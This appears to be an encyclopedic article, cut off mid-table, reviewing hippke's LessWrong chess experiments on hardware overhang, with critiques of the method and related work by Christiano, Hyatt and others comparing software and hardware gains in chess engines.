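# Hippke's chess experiments on hardware overhang: "A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)"

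## Hardware overhang and the first chess measurement, August 2020

Hardware overhang is a situation in which enough computing power for a task already exists but the algorithms waste it, so better software would bring a sudden gain. The idea comes up mostly in forecasts about artificial intelligence. In August 2020 hippke, a user of the online forum LessWrong, posted *Measuring hardware overhang*, which tried to measure the effect in chess by finding how old and slow a computer could have matched the world champion if it had run a modern chess program. hippke concluded that a desktop PC from 1994 could have done so, three years before IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion. In July 2021 hippke redid the measurement and showed more of the sources and steps.

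hippke's worry about AI turned on the difference between what a system costs to build and what it costs to run. Creating a neural network takes orders of magnitude more computing power than running it afterwards (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). Suppose that artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, follows the same pattern. Whoever built the first one could then run many copies on comparatively slow machines that already exist, with what hippke called "a risk of exponential speed-up".

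*Hardware overhang*, a reference page from AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, instead defines an overhang as having enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time somebody writes the software. In the opposite case, the software arrives while the hardware is still expensive, and powerful AI stays rare for a while. LessWrong's wiki entry *Computing Overhang* is closer to what hippke measured, since it concerns new algorithms that use existing computers far more efficiently. Its example is a production-planning benchmark that became 43 million times faster between 1988 and 2003, with hardware contributing a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms a factor of 43,000.

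hippke had a target in mind as well: *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. hippke took Sutton to hold that growth in computing power is worth orders of magnitude and clever algorithms a factor of two or less. Chess has a long history of programs and a good measure of playing strength, so it was a convenient place to check.

### Engines, ratings and Deep Blue

A chess engine is a program that chooses moves by looking ahead through possible continuations and scoring the positions it reaches. Each position it examines is a node, and people usually state an engine's speed in nodes per second. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives the usual scoring scale, in which a pawn counts 100, a knight or bishop 300 to 350, and a queen 850 to 1,000, with adjustments for things like mobility and king safety.

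The number of possible continuations grows exponentially with search depth. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) illustrates this with a game that offers ten moves at every turn. Looking four turns ahead means considering 10,000 positions, and looking six turns ahead means considering a million. Chess positions typically offer 30 to 40 moves.

An engine improves if it runs on a faster machine or skips more of the tree. The classic way to skip is alpha-beta search, in which the engine stops examining a move once it has found one reply that refutes it. By Regan's account, this alone reduces the effective number of branches per turn only to about 6. Later techniques bring it below 2, such as searching unpromising moves less deeply, or giving the losing side a free move to see whether it is still losing. A search ten turns deep covers about 60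 million nodes at 6 branches per turn, but only about a thousand at 2. Real engines don't prune that cleanly, but this is how new software can play so much better on an old machine.

Elo ratings measure the result. They are scores for playing strength in which the difference between two players predicts how they will do against each other. If a player is *x* points above the opponent, the expected share of the points (a draw counts as half) is

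p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400)).

A player with a 200-point advantage has an expected score of just under 76%. Ratings are only meaningful within a rating pool, a set of players connected by games against each other or against common opponents. The world chess federation FIDE rates humans, and lists such as CCRL rate engines. Regan warns that games between computers do not connect to the human system, which makes it difficult to compare an engine's rating with a world champion's.

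That champion was Garry Kasparov, whose rating peaked at 2851. In May 1997 Deep Blue beat him 3½ to 2½ over six games, becoming the first computer to win a match against a reigning world champion under tournament conditions. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes a machine with 30 IBM processors, each controlling up to 16 special-purpose chess chips, for 480 chips in all. It could examine about 200 million positions per second. Hippke considered its algorithms simple by modern standards and attributed its strength to raw computing power. A common PC of the time had a 300 MHz Pentium II.

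### The experiment

hippke chose Stockfish 8 (SF8), a free engine from 2016 and one of the strongest of the classical type, which score positions with hand-written rules and not with a neural network. The experiment needed no old computers. An engine that may look at only a thousandth as many nodes should play about as well as it would on a machine a thousand times slower, so hippke kept a modern PC and rationed the nodes.

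To set the rating scale, hippke calibrated an i7-7700K against the Intel i7-4770K that CCRL uses to test engines, on which Stockfish 11 had about 3500 points. SF8 then played about 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and against a series of older engines, which served as a check on the scale. Memory stayed at 1 GB. To match each node limit to a historical machine, hippke compared old benchmarks of Stockfish and other engines, expressed speed in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and used a list of processors to find the year for each MIPS figure. hippke estimated the error in computing power at perhaps 20%, certainly under 50%, and the error in the dates at up to two years.

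In the comments, hippke gave the numbers behind the curve, starting at full speed and halving the speed at each step. The table below shows points a factor of eight apart, and its last column is calculated from hippke's figures.

| Speed (MIPS) | SF8's rating | Elo lost per halving since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 139,814 | 3407 | – |
| 17,476 | 3318 | 30 |
| 2,184 | 3225 | 31 |
| 273 | 3051 | 58 |
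| 34.1 | 2671 | 127 |
| 4.3 | 1910 | 254 |

SF8 drops to about Kasparov's level, which hippke took as 2850, at 68 MIPS. An Intel 486DX4 at 100 MHz, on sale from March 1994, delivers 70 MIPS. Hippke's list has SF8 at 2831 at 68.3 MIPS, and interpolation puts 2850 nearer 76 MIPS. SF8 on the 486 would therefore be some 15 points short of 2850, with an expected score of 48% instead of 50%, which is too small a difference to affect the conclusion.

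Estimates of the overhang's size vary. hippke put the maximum at a little over ten years, which the post equates with "2-3 orders of magnitude" of computing power, though its summary gives only two. If hardware speed doubles every 18 months, the pace hippke used in the comments, ten years is 6.7 doublings, or a factor of about 100. A factor of 1,000 would take fifteen years. One reader judged from the graph that SF8 matched the engines of about 2000 with roughly 1.5 orders of magnitude less compute, and hippke agreed.

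The higher figure may come from a different comparison, the slowdown that takes SF8 from 3400 points to below 3000, which hippke also put at "2-3 orders of magnitude". That slowdown doesn't measure SF8's lead over older software. The post places the drop at a few thousand MIPS, but on hippke's own list SF8 still has 3260 points at 4,369 MIPS and falls below 3000 only at about 190. A hundredfold gap is the better-supported reading. Regan cites a consistent test from 2014, in which a then-current engine on a smartphone trounced a ten-year-old engine on hardware fifty times faster.

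The gap shrinks on machines from the era of the 386, the chip before the 486. SF8 drops to 1910 points at 4.3 MIPS, well below the 2200 that chess players associate with a master. hippke's explanation is that a very slow computer can't do much, whatever the algorithm.

Neural-network engines performed worse on slow hardware. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, reached about 3000 points on a 200 MHz Pentium, and SF8 needed about half the compute to reach the same rating. This agrees with the list, since such a Pentium delivers around 376 MIPS and SF8 needs about 190. hippke added that an old machine might be unable to run a large network. A reader replied that it could do so slowly by loading the network one layer at a time, and hippke agreed.

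### The "square of compute"

The post's graph has a linear axis for time and a logarithmic one for compute, from which hippke mistakenly concluded that Elo scales approximately with the square of compute. A rising straight line on such a graph means that Elo grows with the logarithm of compute, so each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, whereas under a square law it would quadruple the rating.

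Historical data fit a logarithmic relationship between computing power and chess ratings fairly well. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* models the top rating on a Swedish engine list as rising linearly from 1984 to 2018, and finds no jump equivalent to ten years of progress. Hardware grew exponentially over the same period. Thompson and colleagues studied programs from 1957 to 2019 and found a gain of 242 rating points for every tenfold increase in computing power, or about 73 per doubling. That figure includes gains from better software, because the later programs were also better written. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses a formula for Stockfish alone that gives 99 points per doubling.

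For a single engine, even the logarithmic relationship is only approximate. SF8 loses 30 points per halving at the top of the table and 254 at the bottom.

Elo is a logarithmic scale. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that if Elo rises with the logarithm of compute, then Bradley-Terry strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds between them, follows a power law. At 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, the exponent is 242/400, or about 0.6. For Bradley-Terry strength to grow as the square of compute, Elo would have to rise 800 points per tenfold increase, or about 240 per doubling, and SF8 gains that much only below about 17 MIPS.

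### Challenges to the method

MIPS is a poor measure of computer speed, and by the mid-1980s engineers joked that it stood for "Meaningless Indicator of Processor Speed". Two readers asked how hippke had used it, and the replies aren't quite consistent. hippke told one that MIPS was only a lookup table for the reader's convenience, and that the real calibration was based on the nodes per second that computers of each era could reach. hippke confirmed to the other that the slowdown of SF8 followed the ratio of MIPS.

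This second reader suspected that SF8 would do better on old machines than expected from their MIPS, because memory speed has improved less than processor speed. Fetching data from memory took a 486 about 15 clock cycles, and it can take a recent Intel chip 100. hippke replied with benchmarks of Stockfish 9. An AMD Ryzen 1800, with 304,510 MIPS, examined 14,377,000 nodes per second, and a 150 MHz Pentium, with 282 MIPS, examined 5,626. That is 47.2 nodes per million instructions for the Ryzen and 19.9 for the Pentium. hippke swapped these two ratios in the comment but correctly concluded that the old chip is worse at chess than expected from its MIPS, by a factor of about 2.4, which makes the overhang slightly smaller.

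hippke thought this a small detail, since hardware gained about as much every 18 months. In years it is small. In Elo it isn't, because the 486 sits on the steep part of the curve. If the calibration did rest on MIPS, and if the 486 was as inefficient as the Pentium, SF8 on the 1994 machine would play at around 2630 and not at Kasparov's level. Reaching 2850 would take about 180 MIPS. A 100 MHz Pentium had 188, and that chip also dates from 1994, so the year survives even if the 486 doesn't. (All of this is rough arithmetic on hippke's figures.)

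Memory size matters less. hippke conceded that a 486 almost never had 1 GB of memory, though it could address that much, and estimated the effect at less than a year. Endgame databases, which list perfect play for positions with few pieces, have also grown, and the tables for seven pieces take up 140 terabytes. hippke estimated that these databases add about 50 Elo, which near Kasparov's level is equivalent to less than half a doubling of compute.

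The way ratings work raises two further doubts. First, matches between fast and slow copies of one engine tend to exaggerate rating differences. Regan quotes a team of chess programmers who concluded from such experiments in 1990 that projected gains had repeatedly turned out too high. If that happened here, the slowed SF8 was stronger than hippke's list shows and the overhang is larger, though the games against older engines should have reduced this error. Second, no games link SF8's rating to Kasparov's, which comes from a different pool. An error of 100 points between the human and engine scales would shift the result by less than one doubling, or about a year.

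One commenter objected that Stockfish being orders of magnitude better than Deep Blue shows there was an overhang when IBM built Deep Blue, but doesn't show that there is one today or set an upper bound on it. The commenter gave adding whole numbers as an example of a task that never had an overhang, because the first method a reasonably smart person thinks of is nearly optimal. Chess programs might now be nearly optimal too, or they might be far from it, since nobody had ruled out a method so efficient that a vacuum-tube computer could play perfectly.

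hippke's guess was that future algorithms would gain less than three orders of magnitude on slow machines. The experiment can't test that, because one can only run software that exists. It can be tested a little by waiting, though. By August 2020 Stockfish 11 was already 100 to 150 points ahead of SF8 at full speed, and at 30 points per doubling SF8 would have needed ten to thirty times the compute to catch up. On 2 September came Stockfish 12, with a small neural network that runs quickly on an ordinary processor, and *Estimating Idea Production* records a visible jump in the engine's efficiency from that change. So chess did still have an overhang when hippke published, at least on fast machines, and nobody could have read its size off the graph.

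## The July 2021 post: the measurement rebuilt step by step

hippke returned to the subject in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, posted on 15 July 2021 after the AI researcher Paul Christiano had asked related questions about old and new engines. The main change was the unit. In 2020 hippke had converted SF8's slowdown into MIPS and MIPS into years. Now hippke counted the nodes SF8 examines per move and looked up how fast real computers of each period had run it. This answers the complaint that MIPS ignores slow memory, because a benchmark on a real machine already includes its memory. hippke's new date for SF8 reaching Kasparov's level was 1997, three years later than before, but the post's own figures point to an earlier year.

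### Calibration

hippke first needed one speed at which SF8 had an established rating. The CCRL list gives it 3302 points at 40 moves in 15 minutes on a 2.4 GHz AMD Athlon. For the speed, hippke took a benchmark of 721 kNodes per second on a 2.2 GHz Athlon and scaled it up to 777. (Scaling by clock speed actually gives 787, too small a difference to matter.) The rest is multiplication:

15 minutes ÷ 40 moves = 22.5 seconds per move

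22.5 seconds × 777 kNodes per second ≈ 17.5 MNodes per move

An SF8 that examines 17.5 MNodes per move should therefore play at 3302 Elo on any machine. A four-core PC from 2020 examines roughly 7.8 MNodes per second, so it needs 2.24 seconds per move, or 90 seconds for 40 moves. Hippke matched SF8 with 90 seconds against SF8 with 45 seconds, used the program cutechess-cli to turn the score into an Elo difference, and repeated this for twelve halvings of the time.

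### The ladder of halvings

The table shows selected rows. The last column gives figures that hippke added in the comments for an older engine, Houdini 3, at nearly the same number of nodes.

| SF8, kNodes per move | SF8's rating | Elo lost in the latest halving | Houdini 3's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,476 | 3302 | – | – |
| 8,738 | 3288 | 14 | – |
| 4,369 | 3268 | 20 | 3200 |
| 1,092 | 3205 | 35 | 3028 |
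| 546 | 3097 | 108 | 2913 |
| 136.5 | 2977 | 53 | 2643 |
| 68.3 | 2802 | 175 | 2487 |
| 34.1 | 2716 | 86 | 2308 |
| 17.1 | 2439 | 277 | 2100 |
| 4.3 | 1903 | 335 | 1583 |

The SF8 column has the same numbers as hippke's 2020 list, including 17,476, 34.1 and 4.3, but the 2020 list gave them in MIPS. The ratings beside them differ by at most 45 points. On the Ryzen in hippke's earlier benchmarks, 1 MIPS equals about 1 kNode in 22.5 seconds, so the two lists describe nearly the same curve. The move from 1994 to 1997 therefore comes almost entirely from how hippke dated the hardware.

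The first rung is less certain than those in the second half of the ladder, because hippke played 100 games for it and 1,000 for each of them. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) gives the standard error of a scoring rate *w* over *n* games as √(*w*(1 − *w*)/*n*). For two nearly equal players who never draw, that is 5 percentage points, or about 35 Elo, over 100 games and about 11 Elo over 1,000. Draws reduce the error. In a 3,000-game match between two nearly equal settings of SF8, reported in fastgm's *Stockfish 8*, 85% of the games were draws. At that rate, the error over 100 games would be about 13 Elo, and the first rung's loss of 14 Elo would be barely distinguishable from zero.

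Lower down, successive halvings reduced SF8's rating by 53, 175, 86 and 277 points. Chance doesn't explain this unevenness, because swings of that size should be very rare with 1,000 games each. Timing may be the cause. If hippke simply kept halving the time, SF8 had about 9 milliseconds per move after eight halvings, and small delays in the computer would matter a lot. Adam Hair, who ran a similar experiment described below, limited nodes instead of time because it was more reliable.

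A different problem affects the top of the ladder, where other people measured much larger losses. In *SMP SF Formula*, Jouni Uski quotes a test from the Stockfish wiki in which eight times the thinking time gained 218 ± 16 Elo over 1,000 games. hippke's top three halvings also cover a factor of eight, but their losses total 62 Elo. The node counts were probably comparable, at around 3 MNodes per move for the faster side. A series of matches with Stockfish 9 in rebel13.nl's *Experiments* found a gain of 109 Elo per doubling in very fast games, falling to 45 at 40 moves in 20 minutes.

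The opening positions are a likely cause. The wiki's test used a book of openings, but the command hippke published doesn't include one, so those games presumably all began from the normal starting position. According to the Stockfish developers' FAQ, top engines of similar strength draw almost every game from there, which shrinks the Elo differences. If the differences at the top of hippke's ladder are too small, every rating below them is too high, and the overhang is smaller than it looks.

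Correcting for the exaggeration typical of self-play would instead raise the estimate of the overhang. In 2020 hippke could check for this exaggeration using games against older engines, but the 2021 ladder includes no such games.

### Why extra computing power buys less and less

The search tree grows exponentially with depth, so each doubling of nodes adds roughly the same amount of depth. The extra depth helps less when the search is already deep.

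One reader of hippke's post brought up Belle, a chess machine that Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Laboratories in 1977. In the Computer History Museum's *Thompson, Ken oral history* (2005), Thompson recalled gaining a hundred rating points per doubling in the early 1980s, on a curve that would level off somewhere. He had tested this with 20-game matches between versions of Belle whose search depths differed by one ply (one move by one side). The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version. An extra ply added about 250 rating points, but less above a rating of about 2000.

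The reader doubted that the flattening was real, and suspected that people had mistaken a steady logarithmic or power-law relationship for a plateau. Thompson's data are too imprecise to tell, because a score of 4 out of 20 corresponds to a gap of 241 Elo with a standard error of nearly 100. Heinz reviewed seven such experiments from 1982 to 1997 and judged that none had enough games per match for a confident answer, which would take at least 1,000.

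Heinz then ran the experiment at that size with Fritz 6, a commercial engine, using 14,650 games at depths of 5 to 12 plies. Going from six plies to seven gained 169 Elo, and going from eleven to twelve gained 84. The deeper searcher won 56% of games at the shallow end and 36% at the deep end, while draws rose from 31% to 52% and losses stayed near 11%. Heinz concluded with 95% confidence that returns diminish, but did not establish how quickly. Haworth later redid the calculation in *Self-Play* and found the evidence stronger than Heinz had thought.

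So as depth increases, the deeper searcher wins less often because more games end in draws, not because it loses more often. Hair, whose data appear in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, played the engine Gaviota against itself with twice the nodes. Doubling from 2,000 nodes gained 194 Elo, and doubling from 128,000 gained 124. With draws excluded, the gains were 265 and 245. Most of the flattening in that range therefore comes from draws. A contributor to the TalkChess thread *Doubling of time control* called this a fundamental flaw in the Elo model, since an engine clearly chooses better moves with an hour to think than with a second.

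It matters less for hippke's purpose than for current engines, because each doubling still adds more Elo around Kasparov's level. In rebel13.nl's *time odds matches*, Stockfish 14 gained only 15 to 37 Elo per doubling of time at one to sixteen seconds, with draw rates of 75% to 89%.

### Houdini 3 and what developers tune for

Christiano had based his questions on the common rule that a doubling is worth about 70 Elo. A reader found it hard to reconcile this rule with SF8's small gains above a million nodes per move. Hippke conceded that the rule was "forum wisdom" and added the Houdini 3 data to the graph.

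They come from Laskos, in *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, and are much smoother than hippke's. Doubling from 2,000 nodes gained 303 Elo, with 5,000 games behind the figure. The gain then fell at almost every step, to 79 for the doubling to 4,096 kNodes. Laskos later added one more doubling, which gained 78. As a rule of thumb, Laskos suggested

Elo gain per doubling ≈ 18,100 / (ln *N*)²,

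where *N* is the number of nodes per move. At the top of hippke's ladder this gives about 70, against the 14 hippke measured for SF8. hippke took the difference to show that engines scale differently. Some of it probably does, but the missing opening book could account for some of it too.

Laskos also extrapolated to infinite thinking time and got a rating of about 4870 for a perfect engine. Another forum user summed the rule of thumb instead and got about 4550 to 4600. Both formulas fit the measured range reasonably well, but their ceilings differ by some 300 points, so the ladder isn't much help in estimating how much chess engines can still improve.

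SF8's advantage over Houdini is larger at low node counts. With the baseline of 3200 that hippke assumed for Houdini, SF8 leads by about 70 points at 4 MNodes per move and by more than 300 at 64 kNodes. To reach a rating of 2850, Houdini needs about 370 kNodes per move and SF8 needs about 83 kNodes.

A reader asked whether Stockfish was simply better optimised for small amounts of hardware. hippke thought that nobody optimises for such speeds, but suggested asking a Stockfish developer. Developers want to win competitions, whose games last from 3 to 90 minutes, and they test most changes in games of about 30 seconds because they need to play thousands. Engines search millions of nodes per move in both kinds of game, so hippke considered their performance at 50,000 nodes a by-product. If so, an engine written for slow machines could do even better, and hippke guessed that adapting SF8 to old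 hardware might gain another "factor of a few".

### From nodes to years

To assign years to the rungs, hippke looked for SF8 benchmarks on good home processors of each period, with a price limit of $1,000. The post lists four. The last two columns below are calculated from hippke's speeds and ladder.

| Processor | Year | SF8's speed (kNodes/s) | kNodes in 22.5 seconds | SF8's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
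| 386DX, 33 MHz | 1989 | 1 | 22.5 | about 2550 |
| Pentium, 75 MHz | 1995 | 6.2 | 140 | about 2980 |
| Pentium III, 500 MHz | 1999 | 127 | 2,858 | about 3250 |
| AMD 5950X | 2021 | 71,485 | 1.6 million | above the ladder |

hippke considered the match most reliable at two points, about 200 kNodes per second in 2000 and 100 MNodes per second at the time of writing. Everything before and between them could be wrong by a factor of a few. The oldest machines were the hardest, since SF8 needed recompiling for their smaller instruction sets and had little memory to work with.

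hippke then plotted SF8 against the yearly winners of the Swedish rating list and read off an overhang of about ten years at most. SF8 reached Kasparov's level on 1997 hardware, and engines running on PCs of their own time reached it around 2006. The second date holds up. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* also finds 2006 in the Swedish records, when the engine Rybka 1.2 had 2902 points. hippke remembered the first version as showing "more like a 15 years gap", but *Measuring hardware overhang* had put it at slightly more than ten.

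Readers raised two smaller issues with the graph, neither of which changes SF8's curve. One pointed out that Magnus Carlsen became a grandmaster at 13, years earlier than the graph showed. hippke traced the error to a script that converted dates wrongly, and fixed it. Another asked whether a rating of 2800 meant the same in the 1990s as it does today. hippke replied that the ratings of the top hundred players had risen from about 2600 in 1970 to 2700 because more very good players had entered the game, and didn't think this affected the comparison.

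The 1997 date is harder to defend. On the ladder, SF8 reaches 2850 at about 83 kNodes per move. At 22.5 seconds per move, that is 3.7 kNodes per second, and the 1995 Pentium in hippke's list runs at 6.2. Interpolating between the Pentium and the 386 gives a date of about 1993. By the same method, a typical 1997 machine would run SF8 at 28 kNodes per second. That is nearly eight times the speed it needs, a large gap to describe as "a factor of a few".

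The date stays before 1997 even if the top of the ladder is as wrong as the Stockfish wiki's test suggests. Replacing hippke's 62 points with 218 lowers all the later ratings by 156. SF8 then needs about 9 kNodes per second, which home computers reached around 1995. In an October 2020 forum thread, *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*, Vincent Lejeune estimated that Stockfish 11 would be rated 2900 to 2950 on the same 75 MHz Pentium. SF8 is weaker, so his estimate would put it near Kasparov's level, also in 1995. Lejeune also noted that PCs of the 486 era usually had only 4 to 8 MB of memory.

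Longer games would push the date back further. Tournament players have about three minutes per move, eight times what hippke's calibration allows. In three minutes the 386 from 1989 examines 180 kNodes, which corresponds to a rating of about 3000 on the ladder. That rating shouldn't be taken literally, given the machine's tiny memory and the doubtful link between engine and human ratings, but it shows how much the date depends on thinking time.

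hippke may have mixed up nodes per move and nodes per second. A line through the two reliable points (taking the second as 2022, the year hippke used) reaches 83 kNodes per *second* at the end of 1996, almost exactly hippke's date. An exchange in the comments fits this as well. A reader asked why SF8 at full strength didn't meet the newest engines at the top of the graph. Others pointed out that Stockfish had reached version 14 and that SF8 dated from 2016, which left the curve only slightly off. hippke agreed, and said that moving the 2022 point by a year would fix it. If the graph treated the top rung as 17,476 kNodes per second, it would sit in late 2015, close to SF8's release. At its real speed of 777, it belongs in about 2005. This remains a guess, since hippke didn't publish the formula behind the graph.

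The dates also affect the size of the overhang in computing power, which hippke again gave as two to three orders of magnitude. On the line through hippke's two points, speed grows 500-fold in 22 years, so it grows only about 13-fold in the nine years from 1997 to 2006. A direct comparison gives a factor of about 300, because SF8 needs 3.7 kNodes per second to match Kasparov and a good PC of 2006 ran it at about 1,100 kNodes per second. But the Swedish list was still using a 1,200 MHz Athlon in 2005, and on that chip the factor is closer to 100.

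## Old engines on new hardware: separating software from hardware

hippke's ladder shows how a modern engine fares on an old machine. Paul Christiano also wanted to know how an old engine fares on a modern one. In early July 2021 he posted *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* on LessWrong, which traces progress in chess to three factors: better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers.

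The third factor is programming ideas that only help when an engine can search millions of positions per move. They look like software progress on a modern machine, but they would have been little use to a programmer in 1995. Christiano wanted to forecast what massive investment in software research could achieve, so he cared most about the first factor, but he didn't think public data could separate it from the third.

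### Two matches and a prize

Christiano proposed two matches between an old engine and a new one. In the first, the old engine runs on the hardware of its time, and the tester finds out how little computing power the new engine needs to beat it. In the second, the new engine runs on new hardware, and the tester finds out how much computing power the old engine needs to keep up.

The first match measures improvement at the task the old engine's programmers were working on. It may understate what software research can do, because programmers have since stopped working on that task. The second match measures the same improvement plus adaptation to bigger computers. Christiano gave a hypothetical example in which the new engine needs only 1% of the old hardware, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware. The gain from software would then be a factor of 100 by the first match and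 10,000 by the second, which leaves a factor of 100 for adaptation.

He suggested comparing the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer championship with the version of Stockfish that had won season 20 of TCEC, a competition between engines. He wanted testers to match the old machine's memory and to leave out endgame tables, opening books and learned heuristics if producing them took more computing than the old engine's makers had available.

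Christiano promised at least $1,000 for any plausible version of the experiment and $10,000 for a clean and convincing one with transparent methods. When a reader linked to hippke's 2020 post, he replied that he would probably give hippke $1,000 for it, and would probably have offered about $3,000 if the work hadn't already existed. For the full prize, he still wanted the other half of the experiment, the raw data, and better controls for memory and endgame tables.

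hippke offered to fill those gaps and predicted the result: over 25 years, about 70% of the gain would come from algorithms and 30% from compute. The prediction rested on Stockfish, which had gained about 700 Elo in eight years at constant compute, against 375 that hippke credited to faster hardware. A reader warned that self-play had inflated the 700.

Other readers doubted that chess was worth studying for this purpose. One thought that most recent progress came from neural networks, which nobody could have trained on hardware from twenty years earlier. Another suspected a selection effect, since chess has a long, smooth record because no single breakthrough solved it. Christiano answered that machine learning is also "a slow accumulation of little tricks", and that he would gladly pay for similar studies of other problems, such as factoring.

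### The TalkChess dispute of 2010

Chess programmers had already argued about this in September 2010 on the forum TalkChess. The argument was mainly between Bob Hyatt, the programmer of Crafty, who posted as "bob", and the developer of Komodo, who posted as "Don". In the thread *harware vs software advances*, they disagreed even on how much faster computers had become since 1995. Hyatt thought they were at least 1,000 times faster, and Don thought 100 times.

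Hyatt's 1995 version of Crafty searched about 20,000 nodes per second on a 90 MHz Pentium and 30 million on a six-core Intel i7, a speedup of about 1,500 times. Don had timed the old engine Rebel on a single core. Most of the disagreement was about whether to count the extra cores, because Hyatt's speedup drops to about 250 times on one core. Differences between the programs may explain the rest. Crafty works with 64-bit numbers, which suit the newer chips, while Rebel's programmer wrote it for the machines of its day.

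They also disagreed about whether to credit hardware or software when a programmer rewrites code to suit a new chip. Hyatt counted such changes as hardware progress, since nobody would have made them without the chip. Don counted them as software engineering, though he accepted that a program used to time hardware should suit the machine it runs on. He suggested asking whether a change could reasonably have been made to the program on the old hardware, which is close to Christiano's distinction between the first and third factors.

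Hyatt then ran the games and reported in *Final results* that the 2010 version of Crafty was 360 Elo stronger than the 1995 version on the same modern hardware. Each rating was based on 30,000 games. Halving the old version's thinking time lowered its rating by 76 Elo, and halving it again lowered it by another 88. Hyatt took 80 Elo per halving as typical. After allowing for the inefficiency of parallel search, he estimated the hardware gain at ten doublings, or 800 Elo, so hardware accounted for about two thirds of Crafty's progress.

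Don had read Hyatt's preliminary results the opposite way in *Crafty tests show that Software has advanced more*. He added 300 points to the software gain, bringing it to 677, because the best engine of 2010, Rybka, was that much stronger than Crafty. He also valued a doubling of hardware speed at 60 Elo. At that rate, hardware would have to be about 2,500 times faster to match the software gain, and Hyatt claimed it was only 1,500 times faster. The answer depends on such choices. With 677 points for software and ten doublings of hardware speed, hardware's share is 54% at 80 Elo per doubling and 47% at 60.

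Hyatt recognised that he needed to run both versions on both generations of hardware "to close the loop". He suspected that old Crafty would trail by less if every engine ran on a 1995 Pentium. But a slowed-down Crafty would have needed much weaker opponents than his usual ones, and he decided the test was too much work for no benefit.

### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

hippke's answer to Christiano came on 16 July 2021, in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. The easier of its two experiments compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. For hardware, hippke chose processors from the same two years, again under $1,000. They ran Stockfish at 10 and 78 million nodes per second, so the newer one was about eight times as fast.

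Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times the compute to match Stockfish 13, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. With eight times the compute, it gained 189 Elo. Hippke compared this with two estimates of the Elo gap between the versions. The gap is 379 points on the CCRL list, which includes many other engines, and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests of one version against another.

The larger number is an example of self-play inflation. Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, suggested why a similar effect occurs among chess programs in general: they share strengths, such as short-range tactics, and weaknesses, such as long-range strategy, so their games test fewer aspects of play than games against humans do. Two versions of one engine share even more of these strengths and weaknesses.

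hippke divided the 189-point hardware gain by each gap and concluded that compute explains 30% to 50% of the progress and algorithms explain the rest. This is mistaken because the Stockfish team compares versions at equal compute, so its 631-point gap measures only the software gain. The hardware gain has to be added to it, as hippke did in the earlier prediction. Hardware's share is therefore 189 out of 820 points, or 23%. With the CCRL gap, it is 189 out of 568, or 33%, if CCRL also tested both versions at about the same speed.

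Counting doublings avoids the Elo scale. The new software was worth a factor of 32, or five doublings, and the new hardware a factor of eight, or three doublings. By that measure, hardware accounted for three of the eight doublings, or 38% of the progress.

At Christiano's request, hippke also did the reverse, slowing Stockfish 13 down until it was level with Stockfish 3. This required a slowdown of about 27 times, close to the factor of 32 found in the other direction, so adaptation to bigger computers may have mattered little over these eight years. This is weak evidence because hippke played only ten games. All the Stockfish matches also used 30 seconds per game or less, and hippke could only assume that longer games would give similar results.

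### Rebel 6 on a modern machine

For an older engine, Hippke first considered Fritz, but versions from before 2001 don't support the standard interface that test programs use to run engines. Hippke instead chose Rebel 6, a leading engine of the 1990s that its author, Ed Schröder, had since converted to support it. Stockfish won all 1,000 games in an overnight run. This shows that Rebel is much weaker but not by how much, since any sufficiently large gap could produce a score of zero.

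hippke then rented a cloud server and ran 18 series of games at once. This time Rebel managed 18 draws in 1,911 games, again without a win, which hippke converted to a gap of 941 ± 63 Elo. With Stockfish 13 rated at 3630, Rebel would have 2689 on a modern machine. On a 90 MHz Pentium it had 2415. The whole distance from Rebel on the Pentium to Stockfish on a 2020 PC is 1,215 points, and new hardware closed 274 of them, or 23%.

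The rating gap is unreliable. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), whose list gave Rebel's rating of 2415, said in 1995 that it considered matches between opponents more than 400 points apart meaningless. All 18 draws came in games where Rebel had White. The engines used no opening book, so games could repeat, and the draws may not be independent results.

A bigger problem is thinking time. SSDF's games allowed three minutes per move. hippke's cloud games allowed 60 seconds for 40 moves plus 0.6 seconds per move, which averages 2.1 seconds a move, 86 times less than SSDF's. If Don was right that a modern core runs Rebel about 100 times faster than the Pentium, Rebel had roughly the same amount of computing per move in both tests, and the 274-point difference is very weak evidence about hardware. It may come mostly from using two different rating lists. hippke wondered whether 274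 points was too little for a 200-fold increase in compute, and explained it by diminishing returns.

The 200-fold figure was wrong too. hippke put the cloud games at 17.5 MNodes per move, but 2.1 seconds at 1.5 MNodes per second is only about 3 MNodes. Stockfish's rating of 3630 corresponds to 17.5 MNodes. At 3 MNodes, it would be about 50 points weaker if it loses strength as slowly as SF8 did on hippke's ladder, or 170 points weaker at the usual 70 Elo per doubling. Rebel's rating of 2689 would fall by the same amount.

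Hippke concluded from the two experiments that compute's share of the improvement depends on the period, with compute accounting for about 50% over ten years and 22% over 25 years. Most of that difference disappears when the ten-year figure, which comes from Stockfish, is corrected to between 23% and 38%.

### Why there is no single percentage

Before the experiments, hippke and Christiano had agreed to test an old and a new engine on both old and new hardware. The Rebel test supplies three of the four ratings, all but the new engine on the old machine. hippke took the Pentium's speed to be 90 kNodes per move, and at that speed SF8 rates about 2872 on the ladder in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. If we take all these numbers at face value, we get the following table.

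| | 90 MHz Pentium | Modern PC |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2415 | 2689 |
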